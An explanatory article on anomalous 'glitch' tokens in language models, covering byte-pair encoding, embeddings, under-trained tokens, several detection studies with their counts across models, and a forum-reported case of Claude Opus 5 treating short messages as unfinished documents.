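# Anomalous token embeddings in language models: causes, mechanisms and consequences for reliability

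## How text becomes vectors, and the tokens GPT-3 could not repeat

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, process text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, part of a word, or a few bytes, and has its own number. For each token, the model holds learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the token inside the network. Most tokens occur many times in the training text and have good vectors. A few occur rarely or never, and a prompt that contains one of them can make an otherwise capable model fail at a task as easy as repeating a word. A token that does this is usually called a glitch token, whatever the cause.

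Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, gave the first detailed account of tokens GPT-3 could not repeat. When they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3, to repeat the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" (which includes the leading space), it returned "distribute". They found the unusual tokens while developing a method that searches for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen completion. As part of that work, they ran k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around moving centres, on the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two open models that share GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To interpret each cluster, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. Over many runs they kept finding the same few strings, such as control characters, " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no relation to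 the rest of their clusters. Many of these strings had vectors close to the centre of the full set of token vectors. A web search did not explain the strings, so they asked ChatGPT about them.

ChatGPT changed from day to day and offered no settings, so Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They ran it at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring next token, so the same prompt should give the same text. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists the twelve prompts, all rewordings of one polite request to repeat back a string in single or double quotation marks. The completions fell into several rough categories.

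| Kind of completion | String in the prompt | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| A different word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| A different glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Odd humour | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| Spelling out something else | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
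| Talk of permissions | several | "You are not allowed to access this page." |

The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common each kind was. They did estimate that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the same models repeat without trouble. Nobody involved could explain why. The output also varied between runs at temperature 0, where the string " guiActiveUn" yielded "You are not a robot." about as often as the banana response. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several next tokens had almost equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

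They then tested all 50,257 tokens with the same kind of prompt. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand, and asking ChatGPT to repeat those in lists of fifty narrowed them to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". Most of the confused ones are word endings that seldom stand alone, such as "bsite", which came back as "website".

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string reveals little about whether they can. Rumbelow and Watkins instead gave these models a prompt with three strings, each followed by its copy, and then a fourth string to copy.

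| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows that all three models copied random letters and digits far better than they copied "EStreamFrame", so the strangeness of a string cannot explain their failures. A tokenizer splits a random string into short, common pieces that the model has already seen in training, whereas "EStreamFrame" is a single token. Greater size did not help GPT-J, which is much larger than both GPT-2 models but did no better than the small one.

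### " davidjl" in GPT-4

By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT had stopped failing in this way, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. GPT-4, released in March, uses a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. This vocabulary splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five ordinary tokens (" Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik", "arp"), which GPT-4 handles without difficulty. But the new vocabulary has its own glitch tokens. In April *SmartyHeaderCode*, a forum post, reported searching tokens 98,000 to 99,999 and finding three strings GPT-4 could not repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". Of these, only " davidjl" had also been a glitch token in the old vocabulary.

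On 8 June, Goodside (2023) published four prompts that made the " davidjl" case well known. GPT-4's replies gave the string as "jndl", "jdnl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison (2023) recorded the prompts the same day in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. One prompt asked GPT-4 to repeat the string. Another asked how many letters the username had, and the reply, in Willison's transcription, was that "jdnl" has four.

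The failure disappeared when the leading space was removed, because the tokenizer then encodes the name differently. GPT-4 also wrote the name correctly when Goodside supplied it in two or more pieces and had the model join them. He concluded that the model could say the string but could not read it. The claim that it could not read the string is well supported. The claim that it could say it is weaker, since GPT-4 may have written the name as several smaller tokens, in which case the test doesn't show whether it can produce the single token " davidjl".

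Later models have the problem too. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) points to an exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which " Nameeee" came back as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

The strings in these reports became single tokens through byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to build a vocabulary. BPE began in 1994 as a compression algorithm. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which at the time had vocabularies of about 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled other words poorly. A system whose vocabulary includes pieces of words can combine them to represent a word it was not trained on. OpenAI adopted BPE for its GPT models, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls it the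 most popular tokenization algorithm in the widely used Transformers library, where models including Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 use it.

The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size its designer chose. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u+g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", which makes 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. The next most frequent pair is p+u, with 5 + 12 = 17, so u+g is merged first. The course page stops after three merges, and the fourth line below continues by the same rule.

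| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

After the first merge, the count for p+u drops from 17 to 12 because the u in "pug" is now part of "ug", so the algorithm has to recount the pairs after each merge. The finished vocabulary has 11 entries, made up of 7 letters and 4 merged tokens. If they are numbered from 0, with the letters first in alphabetical order, "b" is 0, "ug" is 7, "un" is 8, "hug" is 9 and "pun" is 10.

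To encode new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "bug", which does not occur in the corpus, starts as b, u, g. Merge 1 turns it into b, ug. No other merge applies, so the model receives the numbers 0 and 7. A string that the merges join completely always becomes one token, so typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" into GPT-3 always selected the bad entry.

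The word "mug" would fail in this toy example because the vocabulary has no "m". GPT-2's tokenizer avoids this problem by starting with the 256 possible bytes, which can encode any character in any script. Its 50,257 entries are those 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker for the end of a text. GPT-2 also attaches the space before a word to the word itself, so " davidjl" and "davidjl" go through different merges. A token's number depends on the vocabulary. Willison's number for " davidjl", 23282, is its position in the GPT-2 vocabulary, while its position in GPT-4's is somewhere above 98,000.

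The table also shows that later merges can make an earlier token less common. The token "ug" occurs 20 times after merge 1 but only 5 times after merge 3, all in "pug". A later merge of "p" and "ug" would reduce that count to zero, but "ug" would stay in the vocabulary because BPE only adds entries. A token left over in this way is a fragment token.

### One token's path through the network

When the model receives the number 7, it looks up row 7 in a table that has one row for each vocabulary entry. That row is the token's input embedding, the vector by which the token enters the network. The table has 11 rows in the toy vocabulary and 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each in GPT-2 small. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that the rows are parameters that training adjusts, and that the network receives the token only as its row. Row 7 doesn't record that "ug"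 consists of a "u" and a "g", except through what training may have put there indirectly.

The input embedding becomes the first value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position itself.) Every layer computes changes to this running vector x and adds them on:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + feedforward(norm(x))

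Here "norm" is normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so the next block responds mainly to its direction. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It scores each earlier position for relevance to the current one and adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from them. This lets the "b" in "bug" influence what the network does at "ug", and lets a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. GPT-2 small has twelve such layers, and the largest models have many more.

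After the last layer and one more normalisation, the running vector has become the final state h. The model has to turn h into a prediction of the next token. For this it uses a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, again one per vocabulary entry. The score of entry j is the dot product of its output embedding uⱼ with the final state:

zⱼ = uⱼ · h

This raw score is a logit. It is large when uⱼ is long and points in roughly the same direction as h. The softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

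pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If there are only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0 the model outputs the first candidate, and at higher temperatures it samples a candidate using probabilities computed from rescaled logits.

Repeating a token therefore depends on both vectors. The input embedding has to distinguish the token clearly enough for attention to carry its identity forward, and the final state has to score higher against that token's output embedding than against any of the other 50,256. Either step can fail, and a wrong answer alone does not show which one did.

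Some models tie their embeddings, using one matrix for both input and output, so that uⱼ is the same vector as the input embedding of token j. This saves space. In GPT-2 small, the matrix holds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, of the model's roughly 124 million parameters, so a second copy would add almost a third. An untied model has two matrices, which training can shape differently. Both GPT-2 models in the copying test tie their embeddings, while GPT-J does not. A reader who pointed this out in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up suggested that it made GPT-J worse at repeating rare tokens. The scores give the idea little support, since GPT-2 small copied 21% of the anomalous tokens and GPT-J copied 20%. GPT-2 XL copied 51%, and because both GPT-2 models are tied, something else must explain the difference between them.

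### Training, and what later tuning leaves in place

All these vectors start out as small random numbers. During training, the model processes long stretches of text and, at every position, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is −log p. If the right token was the candidate with 0.67 in the example above, the loss is 0.41, and if it was the candidate with 0.09, the loss is 2.41. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change with each parameter, and an optimiser moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the right answers are already in the text, developers can train on trillions of tokens without anyone labelling them.

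Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies a parameter by (1 − ηλ), separately from the update that reduces the loss. Loss updates counteract the shrinking for parameters in constant use, but a parameter that doesn't affect the loss just keeps shrinking. Developers differ on whether to apply weight decay to embeddings.

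This long first phase, called pretraining, produces a base model that continues text. Developers then fine-tune the same network on a much smaller body of material, such as example dialogues or answers that people have rated, to make it follow instructions. The vocabulary stays the same. If a token does not appear in the new material, the model has no chance to learn what it missed about that token during pretraining.

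The glitch tokens gave some early evidence that their odd behaviour dates from pretraining. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a thread of 2 February 2023, compared OpenAI models that share a base. The base model, code-davinci-002, often produced "distribute" and "disperse" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Among the models tuned from it, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT reliably gave "distribute", and text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". Instruction-tuned models from an older base behaved quite differently. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes the pattern as a fingerprint that matches several tuned models to their base. The comparison rests on a few tokens and on models whose training OpenAI has not fully described, but separate rounds of tuning seem unlikely to have produced two such similar wrong words by chance.

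### The vocabulary comes first

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and they often build it from different text. Karpathy and Turgutlu stress that training a tokenizer is a separate stage with its own data. A developer who wants Japanese text to take up fewer tokens, for example, may add more Japanese to that data so that BPE learns more Japanese merges. The tokenizer then converts the model's training text into numbers, and from then on each row of the embedding table corresponds to one string. Developers can add rows later with random values, but replacing the vocabulary would match existing rows to the wrong strings.

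BPE adds a string to the vocabulary because its parts often appear together in the text used to build the tokenizer, but the model learns the string's vectors from its occurrences in the model's training text. No step in the standard procedure checks that every string added this way appears in the training text at all.

Sennrich and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem in 2015, even with a single body of text. In a footnote they mention the unit "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred in their training text, so the network would never have seen it alone. They met no such units when they tested their system, and said the problem could easily be fixed by undoing merges until only known units remained. They also left infrequent units out of the network's vocabulary, because the list contained noise such as characters from foreign alphabets.

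The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed, as a possible and partial explanation, that the tokenizer's data included web scrapings that were left out of the more carefully selected training text. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traced many of the anomalous strings to a Reddit counting forum and the code of shopping pages. Karpathy and Turgutlu give the same account, which they describe as likely but say nobody has definitively confirmed. They compare the token's row to unallocated memory in a C program, which nothing has written to.

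## What counts as an anomalous token, and how many there are

Some researchers define anomalous tokens by the failures they cause, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" did in GPT-3, and others by how rarely they occurred in training. Their counts differ. Meta's open Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, of which one published method finds 556 anomalous and another finds 22,026.

### Behaviour, training history and the tokenizer

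| Term | What qualifies a token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch token | A model fails a simple task on it | " davidjl" in GPT-4 |
| Under-trained token | It occurred too rarely in training for its vectors to be well learned | "FFIRMED" in GPT-NeoX |
| Untrained token | It never occurred in training | The byte F5, which valid text does not use |
| Unreachable token | The tokenizer never produces it from text | Hand-added emoji in Command R |
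| Special token | A developer added it by hand, usually as a control marker | The marker that opens a text |
| Partial UTF-8 token | Its bytes hold only part of a character | The first two of the three bytes of "€" |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, put the behavioural definition into a formula. They give a model three tasks: repeat the token's string, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and state its length. For "Hello" the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. The model scores 1 for the expected answer to a task and 0 for anything else. The token's glitch score is the sum with its sign reversed:

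C(t) = −(repetition + spelling + length)

A token that passes all three tasks scores −3. One failure raises the score to −2, the threshold, so a token that fails any task counts as a glitch token.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, classify tokens by their training history instead. They call a token "under-trained" if it rarely or never appeared in the training text, and reserve "untrained" for cases with clear evidence that it never appeared. The clearest cases are certain single-byte tokens. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values, so a vocabulary that starts from all 256 has 13 tokens that no valid text can train. Developers rarely publish training counts for other tokens, so Land and Bartolo usually infer under-training from the model's vectors.

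A round-trip test finds unreachable tokens by decoding each token into its string, tokenizing that string, and checking whether the same token ID comes back. When it doesn't, the usual cause is a configuration error or a clash between learned merges and manually added tokens. The test doesn't work for partial UTF-8 tokens, which have no string of their own.

A token can be well trained and still fail a behavioural test badly. One example is the special token that marks the start of a text in Jamba, a model from AI21. Its vectors indicate that it clearly occurred in training, yet when Land and Bartolo prompted Jamba to repeat it, the highest probability the model gave it was about 10⁻⁸. A model reads such a marker at the start of its input and never has to predict it, so training teaches the model not to produce it.

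The developers of Cohere's Command R added more than 1,400 emoji tokens by hand, and the vectors of all of them look untrained. But these tokens are unreachable, so a user who types one of the emoji gets other tokens and never triggers the untrained-looking vector. Unreachable tokens are not always untrained. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them occurred in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to an incompatible change in a tokenizer library.

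The word "anomalous" has no settled meaning either. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) reserves it for entries that come from noisy data, encoding errors or inconsistent preprocessing, and treats under-trained tokens separately. Because this definition depends on origin, it could include strings that occur often in the training text.

### Symptoms and types in seven models

Li and colleagues ran their three tasks on seven models with three vocabularies totalling 182,517 tokens, and found 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of the researchers sorted the replies by hand into five symptoms. The percentages below are shares of the failures on the repetition task.

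| Symptom | Example | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | GPT-3.5 returned "romatic" as "romantic" | 1.91% | 27.25% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declined to repeat a slur | 0.98% | 0.00% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 returned " davidjl" as "justice" | 0.78% | 15.53% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5 answered "BundleOrNil" with words from the prompt | 23.90% | 27.48% |
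| Random characters | GPT-4 returned "]!=" as "]=!=" | 72.43% | 29.74% |

Glitch tokens became famous because models output an unrelated word in place of the string, but this accounts for less than 1% of GPT-4's failures here. Nearly three quarters of the failures are garbled punctuation.

The refused slur should probably not be on the list. Li and colleagues' own definition includes a task only if the model complies without a safety objection, and GPT-4 evidently read the word well enough to object to it.

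They also sorted the tokens themselves by form.

| Form of the string | Example | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words joined together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 2.88% | 20.00% |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 6.31% | 27.42% |
| No letters at all | "]!=" | 47.59% | 5.04% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 34.81% | 1.94% |
| Characters outside ASCII | "réalis" | 8.41% | 45.60% |

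(ASCII is the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Li and colleagues call the strings in the last row "special tokens", a name that most other authors use for control markers.)

The two columns differ largely because the two models' vocabularies differ. In GPT-4, 82% of the glitch tokens contain punctuation or other non-letters, and many of these are pieces of program code. In the Llama 2 model, almost half contain accented or non-Latin characters. This classification describes how a string looks, which helps a little in guessing where it came from, but it doesn't separate rare strings from common ones. For example, "réalis" begins several everyday French words.

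Another finding from the same study suggests that many of these tokens are not under-trained. Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat use the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, were trained on the same data. Yet they share only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about 34%. If a token's rarity in the training text determined whether a model failed on it, the two lists should be much more alike.

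Glitch tokens can also be common in text. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's glitch tokens made up 2.62% of the 415 million tokens in ShareGPT-90k, a public dataset that developers use to train chat models, or almost 11 million occurrences. ShareGPT-90k is not GPT-4's training set, but strings that common in one large dataset are unlikely to be rare in another.

### A strict test of repetition

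Land and Bartolo wanted tokens that fail reliably. They first rank a vocabulary by how under-trained each token's vectors look, leaving out partial UTF-8 and unreachable tokens, and keep the most suspicious 2%. They then test each remaining token with three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible:

- a device that copies its input, shown with 19 solved examples, all using the token under test;
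- an assistant that explains what a phrase means and begins its answer by repeating the phrase;
- a long run of copies of the token, which the model has to continue.

For each of three prompts, the model generates three tokens, and the researchers record the highest probability it gave the target token at any of the three positions. They count the token as confirmed if the highest probability across all three prompts is below 1%.

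| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Jamba | 65,536 | 6 | 0.01% |

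Land and Bartolo give 0.1–1% of the vocabulary as the typical range, and the table includes models above and below it. Jamba's figure is low partly because the test leaves out 1,542 untrained special tokens, 2.4% of its vocabulary, which its developers presumably reserved for later use. Jamba's probabilities are also unusually close to one, which makes it hard for an ordinary token to fall below the threshold.

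The 2% cut-off saves a lot of computing, but it could in principle miss most of the bad tokens. Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo by running the prompts on 49,575 tokens, almost its entire vocabulary. They found 191 tokens below 1%, of which 175 were among the top 2%, so the cut-off missed about 8% of them in this model.

For OLMo, the vectors could also be compared with training data, because its developers supplied the number of times each token appeared in training. The vectors correlated closely with those counts, and the prompt results correlated with the vectors. A confirmed token is therefore very likely to be under-trained. It is less certain that an under-trained token will be confirmed, because the threshold is strict. A token that the model produces with a probability of 2% is not confirmed, although the model will almost never repeat it correctly, and Land and Bartolo acknowledge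 that some tokens that pass the test can still cause wrong behaviour.

### A broad test of three skills

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a detection method that builds on Li and colleagues' three tasks with more varied prompts. In a related preprint, *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues propose a repair for glitch tokens and use GlitchQuiz to find them in ten models, testing every entry in each vocabulary at temperature 0.

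A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails any one of three tasks on it. The model must repeat the string byte for byte, spell it with every character in the right order, and correctly count its Unicode characters, the units that people would normally count as letters and symbols.

Between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary is bad by this standard. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues use the same results to count bad tokens again under two stricter definitions, one that drops the length task and one that keeps only the repetition task.

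| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
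| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 (9.9%) | 31,040 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 (10.9%) | 35,261 (14.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 (11.0%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 11,126 (8.6%) | 15,984 (12.4%) | 20,426 (15.8%) |

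### Why the two Llama counts differ fortyfold

Land and Bartolo's 556 tokens are 0.43% of the Llama 3 vocabulary, while the 22,026 from Tang and colleagues' quiz are 17.17%, about 40 times as many. Land and Bartolo tested the original Llama 3 8B, a base model, and Tang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later release that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. Both models have the same vocabulary size, and the difference between checkpoints seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

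The extra tasks account for part of the difference. With repetition alone, the quiz count falls from 22,026 to 11,733, which is still 21 times Land and Bartolo's figure. If Llama behaves like OLMo, their 2% cut-off explains little of the remaining difference. In OLMo, a nearly complete search added only 16 tokens to the 175 already found.

The remaining difference is how each team tests repetition. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 50%. The token passes Land and Bartolo's test, since 30% is far above 1%. At temperature 0 the model outputs the wrong token, so the token fails the quiz. The quiz also simply asks the model to repeat the string, whereas Land and Bartolo show many copies of the answer first. When simply asked, a chat model may correct what looks like a typing error or drop a leading space. Land and Bartolo saw models drop spaces even with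 normal tokens, and they varied the quotation marks and spacing in their prompts to avoid counting such cases.

The quiz also includes partial UTF-8 tokens, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

The quiz is more lenient in one respect, because it accepts the right string even if the model produces it as several smaller tokens. Land and Bartolo measure the probability of the single token, so a model that could only write the string in pieces would do badly in their test but pass the quiz. The smaller set may therefore include tokens that are missing from the larger one. Running both tests on the same checkpoint would show how much each difference contributes.

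The smaller figure is the better estimate of how many tokens are under-trained, because Land and Bartolo checked their method against real training counts. The quiz figure instead measures how often a model makes some mistake when a user asks about a token in isolation.

### Spelling and counting as evidence

A token's embedding row doesn't list its letters, so a model has to learn the spelling of " hierarchy" from indirect evidence, such as texts that spell words out or split them differently. A token could occur millions of times in ordinary sentences and still give the model little information about its letters.

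Li and colleagues recorded this kind of failure when GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y". The word is common, so its token is very unlikely to be under-trained. The wrong letters resemble the start of "hyphens", a word in the prompt, and may well have come from there.

Failures on the length task are even harder to interpret. Between 15% and 29% of the quiz's glitch tokens fail only this task. Tang and colleagues defend it on the grounds that at least 80–88% of each vocabulary passes, which they take as a sign that the failures come from particular tokens rather than a general inability to count. But tokens differ in many ways besides their training, and a 14-character string is harder to count than a four-character one even if it appears often in the training data.

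The results for models of different sizes give a better indication. The quiz includes two pairs of models that share a vocabulary and family, and subtraction isolates the tokens that each further task adds.

| Failure | Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | Gemma 4, E4B to 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 to 10,049 (−14%) | 23,464 to 21,740 (−7%) |
| Spelling, with repetition correct | 4,846 to 3,439 (−29%) | 11,688 to 7,820 (−33%) |
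| Length only | 5,447 to 2,390 (−56%) | 13,135 to 6,485 (−51%) |

In both families, the larger model has about half as many length-only failures as the smaller one, but almost as many repetition failures. Extra parameters do not supply a string that is missing from the training text. The length task therefore seems to depend heavily on general skill, and spelling falls between length and repetition. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models in each pair may also differ in how they were trained, but it is a good reason to treat repetition as the main test and report the other two separately.

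### Incomplete characters and headless words

Even when a model fails to repeat a string, the cause may not be poor training. For example, a token may contain only part of a UTF-8 character. "€" is encoded as the bytes E2 82 AC, and the signs for the Indian rupee and bitcoin begin with the same two bytes, so a tokenizer that merges bytes may create a token for E2 82. That token could appear often in training, but always followed by a byte that completes a character. The model cannot sensibly answer a request to repeat it alone, because E2 82 is not valid text by itself.

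When a partial token cannot be decoded, Tang and colleagues ask the model to list and count its bytes. Failure at this task is very weak evidence that the token is under-trained. But some partial tokens are under-trained, and Land and Bartolo think many of these are fragments of characters that the tokenizer built in several merges.

The problem also affects a model's output. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that a byte-level tokenizer unavoidably allows a model to generate invalid text. This can happen even if every token is well trained.

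A missing byte token can also cause problems. StarCoder2, an open model for program code, has no token for the byte F1. Its tokenizer substitutes the end-of-text token, so the model may receive a normal token in the wrong place.

Word endings without their beginnings look more like true glitch tokens. GPT-3 had difficulty repeating "ortunately", "ertain" and "acebook", and Qwen3.8-27B fails the quiz on "rastructure" although it passes on "Infrastructure". A token like "ortunately" may often follow "F" or "Unf" in training, but the model has hardly ever seen it at the start of a string. The token's vectors can therefore be adequate even when the prompt is strange, and supplying the missing letters is a reasonable guess at what the user meant.

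But some word pieces are under-trained as well. Land and Bartolo confirmed "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav" as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models. Their prompt showed the model the answer 19 times, so spelling correction doesn't explain the failures. When a user asks a model to repeat a word piece, it fails both on under-trained ones and on those whose spelling it merely corrects. The two can be distinguished only by using easier prompts like this one, or by checking the tokens' vectors or training counts.

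### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post by Hruss from July 2026, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 gave strange replies to a message consisting of "see the below" with a long dash on the next line. The replies read like other people's prompts, and Hruss at first suspected that they were. When asked where the text came from, the model consistently attributed it to the user. Changing the message to "see the story below" produced a story.

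Hruss concluded that the model was behaving like a base model and continuing what it treated as an incomplete message from the user. Another user reproduced the effect about 70% of the time, while a third failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API. The effect also depended on exactly which dash was used, and that sensitivity to a single character does resemble the behavior of a glitch token.

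Austin’s Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, a personal blog post, describes a more systematic test of 1,369 calls to the model with related messages. Three hyphens alone often produced a whole essay or short story, as did two hash signs. Two hyphens and the HTML tag for a horizontal line did not. In Markdown, a common way of formatting plain text, three hyphens draw a line and hash signs introduce a heading, but two hyphens have no such function. The author concluded instead that the model treats these messages as the start of a document it should finish.

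Three of the post's results are evidence against a bad token as the cause. First, several different strings trigger the effect, and all of them are so common in web documents that their tokens are unlikely to be poorly trained. Second, the model reads its input accurately. When the message ended with the line "layout: post", replies began with "_id" or "_title", which extend "post" into the field names "post_id" and "post_title". Third, the effect changes with the context even when the message's tokens stay the same. Three hyphens produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 calls without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), but in none of 24 calls with one that described a user and a messaging interface.

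The evidence is informal. Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and the blog did not test Hruss's exact phrase. But the results support Hruss's reading that the model misjudges whether the user has finished. Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite the forum post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The post fits only the loosest behavioural definition, under which any odd reply to a short string counts.

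For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens. Such loops do not require a bad token either. In one of the runs on Austin's Nerdy Things, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times before it gave its answer, even though few words are better trained than those. Similarly, if a model fails on a prompt that repeats one ordinary word hundreds of times but handles the word correctly on its own, the length of the repetition is a more likely cause than a bad token.

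## How a string gets into the vocabulary but not into the training text

A token can be under-trained if the developer filtered out its sources after building the vocabulary, or took the vocabulary from an older model and trained on different text. Tokens can also be under-trained when the vocabulary and the model are trained on the same text, because BPE keeps pieces that later merges have made redundant. A few entries, such as reserved markers, never came from text.

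### Usernames, shop pages and game logs

GPT-2's vocabulary contains several usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns posting the next whole number. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traced five of them (SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123) to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a chart of its most prolific members. The name davidjl123 became the token " davidjl" because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before merging. Willison gives davidjl123's total as 163,477 posts. Reddit prints the author's name beside each post, so a full scrape of the forum would contain the name at least that often.

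Other strings come from equally repetitive pages. "ForgeModLoader" appears in Minecraft logs, and "wcsstore" appears in the back-end code of online shops. The Japanese for "thirty-one" has its own token, apparently because the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins once sponsored a dungeon in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

*Glitch token catalog*, a forum post, checked how rare such strings were in training. It tokenized OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and counted how many of the corpus's 20,610 files contained each token.

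| String | Likely source | Files |
|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | A Python library for the game service Steam | 0 |
| "cffffcc" | Colour codes in World of Warcraft chat | 0 |
| "EngineDebug" | Error logs from a video game | 3 |
| "catentry" | Inventory pages of online shops | 4 |
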